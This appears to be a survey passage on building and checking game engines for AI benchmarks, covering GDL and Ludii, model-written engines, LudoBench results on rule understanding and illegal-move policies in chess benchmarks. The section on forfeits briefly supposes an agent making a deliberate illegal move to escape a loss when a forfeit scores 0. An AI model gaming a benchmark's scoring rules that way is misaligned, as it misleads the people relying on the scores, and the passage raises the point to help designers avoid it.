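GDL has no built-in boards, decks or arithmetic, so anyone describing a game has to define them again. *Ludii* (Piette, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) reports that a GDL description of tic-tac-toe takes 381 tokens (words and symbols) and one of chess takes 4,392. In the paper's own system, also called Ludii, the same games take 24 and 548. Ludii builds games from *ludemes*, ready-made concepts such as a square board or a line of pieces, and hides the Java code behind them from the person describing the game. In its tic-tac-toe, `(to Mover (empty))` is the entire rule for making a move, and `(line 3)` is the condition for winning.

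Ludii's description is so short partly because it leaves out what happens when the board fills up. By default, a player who can't move has to pass, and if everyone has to pass for a full round, the game is a draw. This is correct for tic-tac-toe, but in English draughts a player who can't move loses. If someone forgets to include that rule in Ludii, the player has to pass instead, and Ludii gives no warning. In GDL, the same omission leaves the player without a legal move, which violates playability. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) describes a trade-off: GDL is transparent and lets a program check that the rules are well formed, while ludemes hide the details and are easier to write and change.

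Game descriptions that are easy to change are useful when a rule is in dispute. Piette and colleagues built Ludii for a project on 1,000 traditional games, each of which may have several interpretations and need hundreds of variant rule sets. A single Ludii file for *Hex* covers many board sizes and a version with the winning condition reversed. A benchmark designer could likewise keep two readings of an unclear rule in one file, run the agents under both, and see whether the ranking changes.

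### Engines written by hand

Most benchmarks use ordinary code. OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's open-source library of games, ran the hand of Kuhn poker at the start of this report. Each OpenSpiel game has its own code to determine the legal moves, the next position, the rewards and what each player can observe, as Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. GDL's keywords define the same things. Ordinary code avoids the slow logical inference that GDL needs, and it can express any rule a programmer can work out.

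In ordinary code, a programmer can also make a ruling without noticing. GDL rejects a circular definition, but an ordinary program runs two conflicting lines in order, like the *Diplomacy* programs that resolve one province before looking at the next.

Writing an engine by hand takes a lot of work for card games, because the cards change what other cards do. Ferry, the invented card that reads "Draw two cards", seems to need only two lines of code, one to take the top card and one to take the next. Suppose the same game contains three more invented cards.

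| Card | Text | What the code for Ferry now has to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Customs House | "Players can't hold more than five cards" | Something may forbid a draw |
| Toll | "Whenever a player draws a card, that player pays a coin" | Something may happen between the two draws |
| Low Tide | "If a player would draw a card, that player takes a coin instead" | The draw may turn into something else, and then Toll doesn't apply |

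Programmers usually handle these cases by making Ferry issue two requests to draw. The engine checks each request against every card that might forbid it, replace it or react to it. Most combinations then work without any code of their own, and a new card that draws needs only to issue the same request. Otherwise, a programmer would have to write a special case for each interaction, both in Ferry and in every other card that draws.

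The difficulty is now in the shared code, which has to fix the order in which effects apply. Suppose Customs House and Low Tide are both in play and a player with a full hand is about to draw. The player gets nothing if the engine applies prohibitions first, but gets a coin if it applies replacements first. Both cards are clear, but neither specifies the order. If the programmer later changes the order to suit a new card, hundreds of old cards may start to behave differently.

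Testing can't keep up with the number of card pairs either, because adding 250 cards to a game that already has 20,000 creates just over five million new pairs. Open-source engines for *Magic*, such as Forge and XMage, face this problem with every new set.

### Engines written by a language model

A language model can do much of this programming. Lehrach and colleagues wanted a program that could play an unfamiliar game well, and instead of asking a model for moves, they asked it for an engine:

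1. A program plays five games with random moves and records every position, the legal moves, the rewards and what each player could see.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reads the rules and the recordings and writes an engine in Python, with the same functions as an OpenSpiel game.
3. Another program turns the recordings into tests. For each recorded move, the new engine has to produce the same position, legal moves, observations and rewards.
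4. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which revises the code. This continues until the engine passes every test or the budget runs out.
5. A search program uses the finished engine to look ahead. It simulates 1,000 continuations before each move and picks the most promising one.

For games with hidden cards, the model also writes a function that proposes what the hidden cards might be, given what the player has seen.

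The researchers tried ten games, including four they had invented so that the rules couldn't be in the model's training data. In nine of the ten, the search program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. The model wrote a correct engine for all five games without hidden information but had more trouble with the five that have it. The table gives the share of tests that the engines passed, first on the five recorded games and then on 10,000 moves from new games.

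| Game | Recorded games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| *Quadranto* | 100% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% |
| *Bargaining* | 100% | 98.3% |
| *Hand of war* | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% |

The model failed on gin rummy even after 500 attempts (the paper's text gives the figures as 84% and 79%, but they are poor either way). Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's multistage scoring, in which a player ends the hand, players lay off cards, and the engine counts what remains and checks for an exception that reverses the result.

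In three of the games listed above gin rummy, the engine passed every test and still made mistakes. With an accuracy of 98.1% per move, a 50-move game would have a 62% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent. They probably cluster in particular situations, so the real figure may be quite different. Accuracy dropped much more between the tests and new games when the recordings left out the hidden information. In that setting, the function for *Bargaining* that reconstructs what a player can't see passed all its tests but scored 67% on new games.

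In these experiments, a separate, correct engine refereed the matches, so a faulty generated engine hurt only the player that planned with it. If a benchmark used the generated engine as its referee, the same fault could affect every agent's score, so a referee needs to be more accurate than a planning tool.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind current models. In 2026, AI agents wrote Ma and Wang's engine for *Hearthstone Battlegrounds*, a game far larger than gin rummy. Researchers are also trying to get small models to write engines. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a search program can start to play as soon as the code runs, assuming the rules in it are right. Better models are more likely to write code that runs and matches the text they were given, but that doesn't help if the text leaves a case open.

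### What to do with an edge case

Whoever writes the engine will have to decide some cases that the rulebook doesn't settle. The designer has five main options, which differ in fidelity (how close the result is to the game people play), coverage (how much of the game remains) and comparability (whether scores from different agents, or from people, measure the same thing). In the table's example, a player with five cards in hand plays Ferry, and the rulebook has a limit of five.

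| Option | What happens to Ferry | Fidelity | Coverage | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a published ruling | Draw both cards, then discard down to five | High, if players follow the ruling | Complete | Good, until the publisher changes the ruling |
| Fix a reading and document it | Stop drawing at five | Uncertain | Complete | Good between agents, weaker with people who read the rule differently |
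| Remove the component | No Ferry in the deck | Reduced | Loses the card and all its combinations | Good between agents, but people need the same deck |
| Restrict the game | Ferry is playable only with four cards or fewer in hand | Reduced | Loses only the unclear case | Good between agents, but people need the same restriction |
| Call in a human or model referee | The referee decides when it happens | Possibly high | Complete, including cases nobody foresaw | Poor, unless each ruling binds later games |

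A published ruling is usually the best choice. It settles the question as experienced players expect, and an agent that has learned it from training data will plan correctly. The designer should record the ruling's date, because publishers revise their rulings. If no ruling exists, a documented interpretation is almost as good for comparing agents, provided the agents receive the document too.

Removing a component is easy, but the cards that cause disputes tend to be those that interact most with other cards, and these interactions are why the benchmark designer chose a complex game. Removing one card does little harm, but removing every card that has ever raised a question leaves a simpler game under the same name. Restrictions have the same drawback on a smaller scale, and they also require the agent to remember a rule that no ordinary player has heard of.

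People handle the problem with a live referee, the only option that can deal with a case nobody predicted. But human referees are slow and expensive when a benchmark runs hundreds of games, and a model acting as referee may rule differently on the same case, so two agents could be scored under different rules. The obvious fix is to write down the first ruling and build it into the engine, which turns this option into a documented reading. Any earlier games that received a different ruling then have to be replayed. It makes more sense to use the referee before the scored games begin, as Ma and Wang did.

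### Checking the engine

After all these decisions, the engine may still not do what its designer intended. The common ways to check it have different blind spots.

| Method | How it works | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Case suite | The engine resolves positions for which people have worked out the correct results | Cases that nobody thought to include |
| Two independent engines | Both process the same moves, and a program compares the results | Misreadings that both programmers share |
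| Replay of human games | The engine processes recorded moves and has to reach the recorded result | Illegal moves that it would allow, and situations that people avoid |
| Random play | A program makes large numbers of random moves and looks for crashes, endless games and positions without a legal move | Wrong results that look normal, and positions that take skill to reach |
| Outside audit | Someone who knows the game but didn't build the engine examines its code and its games | Whatever the auditor has no time to look at |

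Replays of human games test an engine on real play, but they hardly test whether it rejects illegal moves, because almost all the recorded moves are legal. A chess engine that wrongly lets the king castle across a square under attack would replay practically any library of legal games without a mistake, since nobody in those games makes that move. It would still offer the move to an agent that picks from its list of legal moves. Lehrach and colleagues' tests avoid this gap because their recordings include the full list of legal moves at every step.

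Comparing two engines works best when the people who wrote them haven't influenced each other. If both engines follow the same misleading sentence in the rulebook, they will agree on the wrong result. Two engines written by the same language model probably share more mistakes than two written by different people. When the engines disagree, someone still has to find out which is wrong. Ruan and colleagues had this problem when their model checker gave an unexpected result, because either the description of the game or their translation of it could be faulty.

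For a very small game, a program can check every position and move. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, compared a model-written engine for tic-tac-toe with a correct one across all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 moves, and found no error that could affect play. The engine did list legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over. A search program never requests moves in those positions, but a carelessly written harness might. Complete checks soon become impractical as games get larger. *Trike*, another board game in the same study, has more than three million reachable positions on a small board.

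### Why an engine can match every recorded game and be wrong

Aguilar Martín also built a case in which testing on recorded games fails. The game is a small relative of chess on a 5 × 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Random players usually lose a general long before that, so this rule decides only 2.5% of their games, but it decides about half of the games between skilled programs.

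If a rule decides a proportion *r* of random games, the chance that it decides none of *N* recorded games is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. In that case, an engine that lacks the rule can still agree with every recording.

| Recorded random games | Chance of missing a rule that decides 2.5% of games | Chance of missing a rule that decides 1 game in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 8% | 99% |
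| 200 | 0.6% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

Aguilar Martín gave a GPT-5.4 model the rules without the extra rule, along with recordings of games played under the full rules, and had it write 20 engines. For ten of the engines, the recordings included a game decided by the extra rule, and none of these engines could pass all the tests. For the other ten, the recordings included no such game, and nine engines passed every test. Search programs that planned with those nine won 34.5% of their games (counting a draw as half a win) against an opponent that planned with the correct rules, compared with 49.9% when both sides used the correct rules. Some of this drop came from other flaws in the generated code. Planning with a hand-written engine that lacked only the extra rule lowered a player's score by 9.1 percentage points.

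If an engine like this were the referee, roughly half the games between skilled players would end in a draw even though the rules award one of them a win. The designer, testing with random games, would see a wrong result about once in 40 games, or not at all.

More recordings didn't fix the engines. Even when Aguilar Martín supplied examples of the missing rule in action, the models coded only the rules they had been given and didn't infer the missing one. Stronger models may do better, but the reliable fix is to complete the written rules. A recorded game that contains the rare case is still useful because it shows that the rules are incomplete.

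In small games with complete rules, Aguilar Martín found no engine that passed the tests and then failed in skilled play. Attempts to produce such a failure by adding a rule to *Connect Four* didn't work either, because the rules that mattered to skilled players also came up often in random games. The risk of such failures is greatest when skilled and random players reach very different positions. This is probably true of long card games, because their strongest combinations can take many deliberate turns to assemble.

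It therefore helps to test an engine on even a few skilled games. For another game, which Aguilar Martín designed so that random tests would miss errors, an engine with a fatal error passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with one played by a strong search program exposed the error, with 4 mismatches in 8,190 checks. That comparison needed a second engine known to be correct, which the designer of a new benchmark rarely has. Instead, a person with the rulebook can go through the best agents' games and check the turns that decided them.

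## Whether models understand the rules they are given

An agent can play badly because it misunderstands the rules, even when the game engine implements them correctly. The gaps in its understanding differ depending on whether it learned the rules from its training data, from a rulebook supplied with the task, or by trying moves and watching what happens.

### Training, rulebook, or trial and error

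A model can learn rules in training without seeing them written down. Othello is a board game in which players place discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. It predicts legal moves very accurately in new games, according to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect from the model's internal activity whether a move was legal and, if it wasn't, which rule it broke: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, or playing out of turn.

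General-purpose models learn popular games from their training data, which may mix several editions of the rules. The data may contain very little about obscure games.

A rulebook can give an agent rules it doesn't know, if the agent can use it. Programs used game manuals well before today's language models. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) describes one that played the computer strategy game *Civilization II*. The program simulated many possible continuations of the game, and a neural network estimated the value of each action from the state of the game and the text of the manual. The simulations already obeyed the rules, so the manual only had to help the program choose between actions. A language model given only a rulebook must also work out what the actions do.

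An agent can also learn the rules by experiment. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) started *Minesweeper* with no rules and, as it played, wrote its own rulebook, which covered everything from the meaning of each symbol to the aim of the game. A similar agent in *Memento 3* (2026) cleared all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that states no rules. Such an agent learns the engine's version of the rules, including any mistakes, but only for situations it has met. In the Ferry example, it would discover the engine's limit only by playing Ferry with a full hand.

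### Why a low score doesn't identify the problem

To make a good move, an agent has to read the position correctly, know the relevant rules, apply them, and choose well among the options. A mistake at any of these steps produces a bad move, and the final score doesn't show which step went wrong.

Models can still play badly when the game engine lists the legal moves for them. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested small language models with such a list on a newly designed strategy game. They made no illegal moves, but they lost every game to a rule-based program and most of their games to a player that chose legal moves at random. Two of the models averaged 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn, compared with 2.8 for the random player, and ended their turns with units idle and resources unspent.

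This looks like terrible strategy, but the models may also not have understood what the units and resources were for. A list of legal moves doesn't show what the moves do or how the game is scored.

Larger models can do much better with the same help. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on ten Eurogames in which the engine also lists the legal actions. On average, a random player finished ahead of 0.8% of its opponents, while the 12 combinations of model and harness finished ahead of 16.0% to 75.6%. Illegal moves can't explain a gap that wide, but misunderstood rules might account for part of it.

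### LudoBench

The picture questions that Peper and colleagues wrote form a benchmark called LudoBench, which tests understanding without asking models to play a whole game. Each of the 638 questions has a single correct answer. They cover five games, from the four-page *Kingdomino* to the 44-page *Pax Renaissance*, and fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Example from *Kingdomino* | Questions | Average of nine models | Hobbyist players |
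|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How many crowns are in the picture? | 200 | 63% | 96.7% |
| 2. Applying rules | How many points does this kingdom score? | 200 | 36% | 89.1% |
| 3. Short-term planning | Which new tile would add the most points? | 238 | 8% | 82.2% |

The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and GPT-5.1; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro performed best overall. The best models scored about 76% on the first tier but below 13% on the third.

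The hobbyists were three students who together answered 395 of the questions with the rulebook at hand. They had also watched tutorials and practiced the games, so they had more preparation than the models. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from November 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

Results varied a lot between games. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 83.6% on the perception questions for *Res Arcana*, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30% on those for *Carcassonne* when given the rulebook as page images. Models often missed or miscounted small pieces that were partly hidden, and had trouble with rotated cards. Cluttered pictures are probably much of the reason, since *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on different games, found their perception adequate for making decisions.

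The highest score on the second tier was 75%, by o3 on *Kingdomino* with the rulebook as page images. The only score above 20% on the third tier was Gemini 3 Pro's on *Res Arcana*, with a text rulebook.

Planning was hard for models even in *Kingdomino*, which has the fewest rules of the five games. Nine models answered each question under three rulebook conditions, and all 27 answers were wrong for 60% of the *Kingdomino* planning questions, compared with 50% across all five games. A *Kingdomino* player can place a tile in many positions and orientations, and models struggled to work through them.

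### What the rulebook added

Peper and colleagues asked every question under three conditions: with no rulebook, with the rulebook's text, and with images of its pages. Without a rulebook, a model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

The text raised every model's average score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gained the most, at nearly seven percentage points. This average includes the perception questions, which don't require any rules. If the whole gain came from the other two tiers, it would be about ten points on those tiers, which is useful but still leaves most of the difficulty.

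Page images had mixed effects. They helped the OpenAI models and Claude, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with them than with no rulebook at all. (Claude's result leaves out *Catan* and *Pax Renaissance*, because their page images didn't fit in its context window, the amount of input it can take at once.)

One possible reason is that models sometimes copied the rulebook's worked examples instead of looking at the position. In one *Pax Renaissance* question, GPT-4.1, which had the text rulebook, wrongly answered that only one victory condition was active. The researchers suspect it took this answer from the rulebook, where only that condition is active.

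But the text version of a rulebook leaves out its pictures. The *Pax Renaissance* rulebook uses pictures to explain its symbols, and when GPT-4o was asked to name a symbol on one of the game's cards, it answered "Law" instead of "Patron".

To find out where answers went wrong, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o had found the relevant rule and whether it had answered correctly on 30 rule questions about *Pax Renaissance*.

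| Rulebook | Found the rule | Found the rule and answered correctly | Correct without finding the rule | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Text | 22 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Page images | 27 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Either version of the rulebook raised the number of correct answers for this game from 4 to 15 or more. GPT-4o found the relevant rule more often with the images than with the text, but it then answered 12 of those 27 questions incorrectly. In one case, it correctly stated that blue pawns on the map represent a player's concessions, then counted four of them when there were two. A clearer rulebook wouldn't have fixed this error, because GPT-4o misread the map.

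The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only 30 questions and one fairly old model, but the difference between scores with and without a rulebook is too large to be due to chance.

A correct answer can also be misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model that the researchers examined separately, had to identify which king a queen in *Pax Renaissance* could marry. It reported that it couldn't read the list of suitors on her card, assumed that the card's location was Hungary, and answered "Hungary", which was correct only by luck.

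### A wrong score in *Kingdomino*

In *Kingdomino*, players build a kingdom from dominoes. Each half of a domino shows a type of terrain, and some halves also have crowns. In one LudoBench question, the model has to work out the current score of a kingdom from a picture.

1. The picture shows five connected squares of grassland with three crowns between them, and a single square of swamp with two crowns.
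2. Under the rules, squares of the same terrain belong to one territory if they connect horizontally or vertically. Each territory scores its number of squares multiplied by its number of crowns.
3. The correct score is therefore 5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 17.
4. The model counted only three grassland squares, because it left out those that weren't right next to a crown. It calculated 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11.

The model read the picture correctly and used the right formula, squares multiplied by crowns, but it got the definition of a territory wrong. A territory includes every connected square, however far it is from a crown.

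In a full game, the same mistake would look like poor strategy. Suppose the model could add a plain grassland square at the far end of the territory, away from the crowns. The square is really worth three points, because the territory grows from 5 × 3 to 6 × 3. Under the model's version of the rule it is worth nothing, so the model would probably choose another domino. All its moves would be legal, so the game record would show repeated poor choices but not the misunderstood rule behind them.

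Answers to harder questions can contain several mistakes. For a kingdom with the same two territories, o1 had to choose the best domino and predict the final score. It put the current score at 36 instead of 17, counted a bonus that was no longer possible, and placed the two halves of a domino in different parts of the kingdom. It predicted a final score of 57, but the highest possible was 38. The benchmark marks this answer wrong, as it would an answer with one small arithmetic error.

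### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the task and checking how the result changes.

| Experiment | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rulebook | The score falls | The model was using the rulebook |
| | The score stays high | The model already knew the rules |
| | The score stays low | The model couldn't use the rulebook, or its problem lies elsewhere |
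| Change a familiar rule | The model follows the old rule | It is relying on memory of the usual game |
| Ask for every legal move | The list is wrong | The model has misunderstood the rules or the position |
| | The list is right but the play is poor | The strategy is weak, or the model has misunderstood what moves do or how they score |
| Supply a correct description of the position | The score rises sharply | The model was misreading the position |
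| | The score stays low | The problem lies in the rules or the strategy |

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) presents VLM-Fix, a test that shows a model the same board under the usual winning condition and under its reverse, where a line of three might lose instead of win. A control question checks only whether the model can identify who made the line. If it can, but still names that player as the winner under the reversed rule, it has read the board correctly but failed to apply the rule it was given.

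A researcher can also keep the rules and disguise the game. Suppose two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, because the numbers can be arranged in a 3 × 3 square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A model that had only memorized good tic-tac-toe moves should do much worse at the number game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on several disguises of tic-tac-toe, with 100 games per model on each, and found that they could often adapt. They may have recognized the game and used what they remembered, so the result doesn't prove that they reasoned from the rules.

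*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* tested models on 35 games written in GDL, a formal language for game rules, with meaningful names such as "capture" either kept or replaced. Models had to give the exact position after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time with the original names, 64% with random strings of characters, and 52% with unrelated dictionary words. Names with the wrong meaning seem to be more confusing than names with no meaning.

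The researchers call the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini. But GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 39% to 8% with random strings and to 1% with dictionary words, so its success depended heavily on familiar names.

One of these games, *Farmers*, also had incomplete rules. Players should lose the goods they hold when they buy or grow a different kind, but the written description left this out. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked about mistakes in the rules. During the test, the models assumed that the missing rules existed, and their answers were marked wrong. A person might well have made the same assumption. When a rulebook is incomplete, this kind of test can penalize a model for understanding what the author meant.

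The researchers also gave the models a position and asked for every legal move. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a perfect list 84% of the time across the 35 games, but only 15% in chess. In *Battlebrushes*, where pieces move in four directions, models sometimes listed diagonal moves, which the rules don't allow.

The chess figure sounds worse than it is, because a single missing or extra move makes the whole list wrong. If a position has 30 legal moves and a model independently gets each one right 94% of the time, its list will be perfect only about 16% of the time.

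Gemini was better at working out the effect of a move it had been given, and produced the exact next position 96% of the time. If errors were independent, it would be right about 80% of the time after five moves, but it was right 73% of the time. A model can therefore understand each rule fairly well and still lose track of the position when it plans ahead.

*Lost in the Grid* (2026) uses a puzzle in which a player walks around a grid and pushes objects. Only the next two cells in the direction of a move determine whether it is a step, a push or blocked. When the researchers stated what those two cells contained, four of the entries in their comparison were right 93–99% of the time. The researchers concluded that three of the models knew the rules and had been failing to find the right cells on the board. MiniCPM-V 4.6 was right only 22.7% of the time with the same help and never predicted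 a blocked move, so it evidently did not know the rule.

Other studies attribute more of the errors to how models handle the rules. *Seeing Without Understanding* found that models misapplied rules even when they had read the board perfectly. In chess, *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, without extra training, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL did worse than picking legal moves at random, whether they were given a picture of the board or a text description of the position. Errors in reading the picture therefore can't be the whole explanation. The weakest step apparently differs between models and games.

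*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) treats perception and strategy as largely independent abilities because scores for the two were only weakly correlated across 13 models (ρ = 0.34, p = 0.255). But 13 models are too few to support that conclusion, and the data are also compatible with a fairly strong correlation.

Some benchmarks build these comparisons into their design. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) scores perception, question answering, rule following and full play as separate tasks. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness with perception, memory and reasoning modules that researchers can switch on and off.

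Researchers can separate a model's understanding of the rules from its skill at choosing moves by having it write the rules as code and letting another program choose the moves. Lehrach and colleagues did this when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a game engine and a search program plan with it. If the engine is correct and the search program wins where the model had lost, the model's weakness was in choosing moves. If the engine is wrong, its errors show which rules the model misunderstood, as with the scoring in gin rummy. The test favors the model, though, because Gemini could also learn from recorded games and error messages, while an agent in the middle of a game may have only the rulebook.

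## What happens when an agent breaks a rule

An agent that misreads a rule or a position will eventually try an illegal move. When people play together, another player points out the mistake and the game goes on. A benchmark needs an *illegal-move policy*, which is a fixed response to every such attempt. The choice of policy can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Five policies

Suppose the designer of the Ferry game has decided that players can play Ferry only with four or fewer cards in hand, and an agent with five cards tries to play it.

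| Policy | What happens | What drops out of the score | What enters the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the legal moves | Ferry isn't on the list, so the agent picks something else | Knowing which moves are legal | Care in copying a move from the list |
| Reject and retry | The harness returns an error, and the agent tries again | Being right the first time | Correcting a mistake from feedback |
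| Substitute a random legal move | The engine plays another card for the agent | Most of the cost of illegal moves | Luck, and how good random moves are in this game |
| Forfeit | The agent loses the game | Everything it would have done afterwards | Reliability over a whole game |
| Check afterwards | The agent draws its cards, and a checker later marks the turn illegal | Nothing | Record-keeping, and the accuracy of the checker |

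Giving the agent a list of legal moves is the most generous policy, but it can reveal information the designer meant to hide. If an invented card called Embargo is playable only when the opponent holds Ferry, its appearance on the list reveals that the opponent has Ferry. Allowing retries without penalty leaks the same information, because the agent can try Embargo every turn and learn from the error message.

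Random substitution can hide a complete failure to play. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models at chess against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. More than ten of the models scored 0%, often because they couldn't follow the instructions for making a move. If random legal moves had replaced unusable answers, a model that never gave a usable one would have played just like its opponent and scored about 50%. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, actually scored above 50%.

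A forfeit must score no higher than an ordinary loss. In Game Reasoning Arena, a framework by Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. According to its documentation, *Game Loop & Environment Design*, the framework logs an illegal action and ends the game, and the sample code only marks the game as cut short. If a designer scored that unfinished game as 0, an agent about to lose would do better to make an illegal move.

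### Why a retry helps less than it should

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of trying an illegal move on each of *n* turns, and the first illegal move loses the game. If errors are independent, the share of games it loses this way is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1% chance of error, that is about 33% over 40 turns and about 98% over 400 decisions, a realistic number for a long card game.

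Allowing one retry prevents most forfeits if the two attempts fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of failing, both fail on one turn in 10,000, and the agent forfeits only 0.4% of 40-turn games. Typing errors roughly fit this assumption, since the agent will probably enter the move correctly the second time. Misread rules don't, because the same misreading can cause both attempts to fail. If an agent has misread the rules and treats Ferry as playable with five cards, an error message that reads only "illegal move" doesn't identify the mistake, and the agent may play Ferry again.

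The important figure is therefore how often a retry fails after the first attempt has failed. The first attempt fails 1% of the time throughout the table.

| Chance that the retry also fails | Share of 40-turn games forfeited |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.4% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 100% | 33% |

In August 2025, Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, opened its Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament for eight language models. The harness allowed four attempts at a legal move, and a model that failed all four lost the game. Pinhata (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 this way, none of them lasting more than eight moves. Kimi K2 could follow known openings, but after that it sometimes got wrong how pieces moved or which squares they were on.

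Independent errors can't plausibly explain these four losses. On another chess leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, 81.5% of Kimi K2's moves were legal at the first attempt, over 289 games. At that rate, four independent attempts would all fail on about one move in 850, and the chance of losing all four games this way within eight moves each would be less than one in 100 million. Kimi K2 may have done worse in Kaggle's harness, which is different, but even if half of its first attempts failed there, the chance would be only about 3%. Retries aren't independent if the agent is wrong about the position, because they all start from the same mistaken board.

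A retry is more useful if it comes with an explanation. In Kaggle's guide for harness writers, the harness gives the model its previous response and the illegal move. A harness could also give the reason, such as "Ferry needs a hand of four or fewer". The agent would then probably recover, but it would have learned a rule during the test that other agents knew from the start.

Errors also cluster across turns, but this makes forfeits less common. An average error rate of 1% per turn gives an average of 0.4 illegal attempts in a 40-turn game. If these all come from one misunderstood card that turns up in a fifth of games, immediate forfeit can end at most 20% of games, rather than the 33% expected if errors were independent. To predict a policy's effect, designers need to know how often errors occur and which situations cause them.

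### Policies and results in current benchmarks

The benchmarks in the table below combine these policies in different ways. One of them, *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers eight board and card games and uses conventional game programs of graded strength as opponents.

| Benchmark | Help with legal moves | When a move fails | Rule-breaking reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle Game Arena chess, August 2025 | No tools or move validation | Four attempts, then a loss | 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses |
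| LLM Chess, December 2025 | A list on request | Three attempts at each step and ten steps per move, then a loss | 24.4% of games for reasoning models, 71.9% for others |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, November 2026 | The board and past moves | One retry, then a loss | 0.2% to 1.8% of first attempts by three recent models |
| Game Reasoning Arena, August 2025 | A list in every prompt | The game ends | No rates published |
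| BotzoneBench, February 2026 | A list in every prompt | A decision over 300 seconds is an error; games cut off by technical faults are replayed | Models "consistently followed game rules" |

The reported rates use different units. The Kaggle figure is a share of one model's losses, the LLM Chess figure is a share of games, and the Lichess-based leaderboard's figure is a share of moves. Even when a small share of moves is illegal, a large share of games can be affected. On the November 15, 2026 version of that leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort made a legal move at the first attempt 99.8% of the time, GPT-6 Astra at high effort 99.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort 98.2%. If errors were independent, these models would make at least one illegal attempt in about 8%, 18% and 52% of 40-move games, respectively. The Gemini and Claude rates come from only 13 and 11 games.

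Older models often had much lower legal rates. Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024, scored 53.8%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had reached 99.6% in 2023. Among models that almost always move legally, the legal rate is a poor indicator of how well they play. Claude Fable 5.1 at high effort lost all four of its games without attempting an illegal move.

Kaggle's results mix the two abilities. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) gives the 78% figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model was unusually prone to illegal moves, and most games in the exhibition ended in checkmate, according to The Spectator. On the first day, however, only one of the four matches had more checkmates than forfeits.

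Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that Kaggle bases its ranking on a much larger set of matches, in which every model plays every other, rather than on the exhibition. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports at least 40 matches per pairing and estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for xAI's Grok 4. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

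### When the policy decides the ranking

LLM Chess shows how much can depend on the treatment of forfeits. A draw counts as half a win, and breaking off the game counts as a loss. The percentages that Kolasani and colleagues publish for two models correspond to these results over 30 games each:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 7 | 0 |
| Draws | 5 | 29 |
| Losses by checkmate | 0 | 1 |
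| Losses by failing to make a valid move | 18 | 0 |
| Score under the benchmark's policy | 32% | 48% |
| Score in finished games only | 79% | 48% |

Qwen2.5-Max never won against an opponent that moves at random, yet it ranks above a model that won seven times. If the benchmark excluded unfinished games, DeepSeek-R1 would lead by a wide margin. But that could overstate its ability, because the games it finished may have been easier. The original ranking is more useful for choosing an agent to complete a long task than for judging which model understands chess better.

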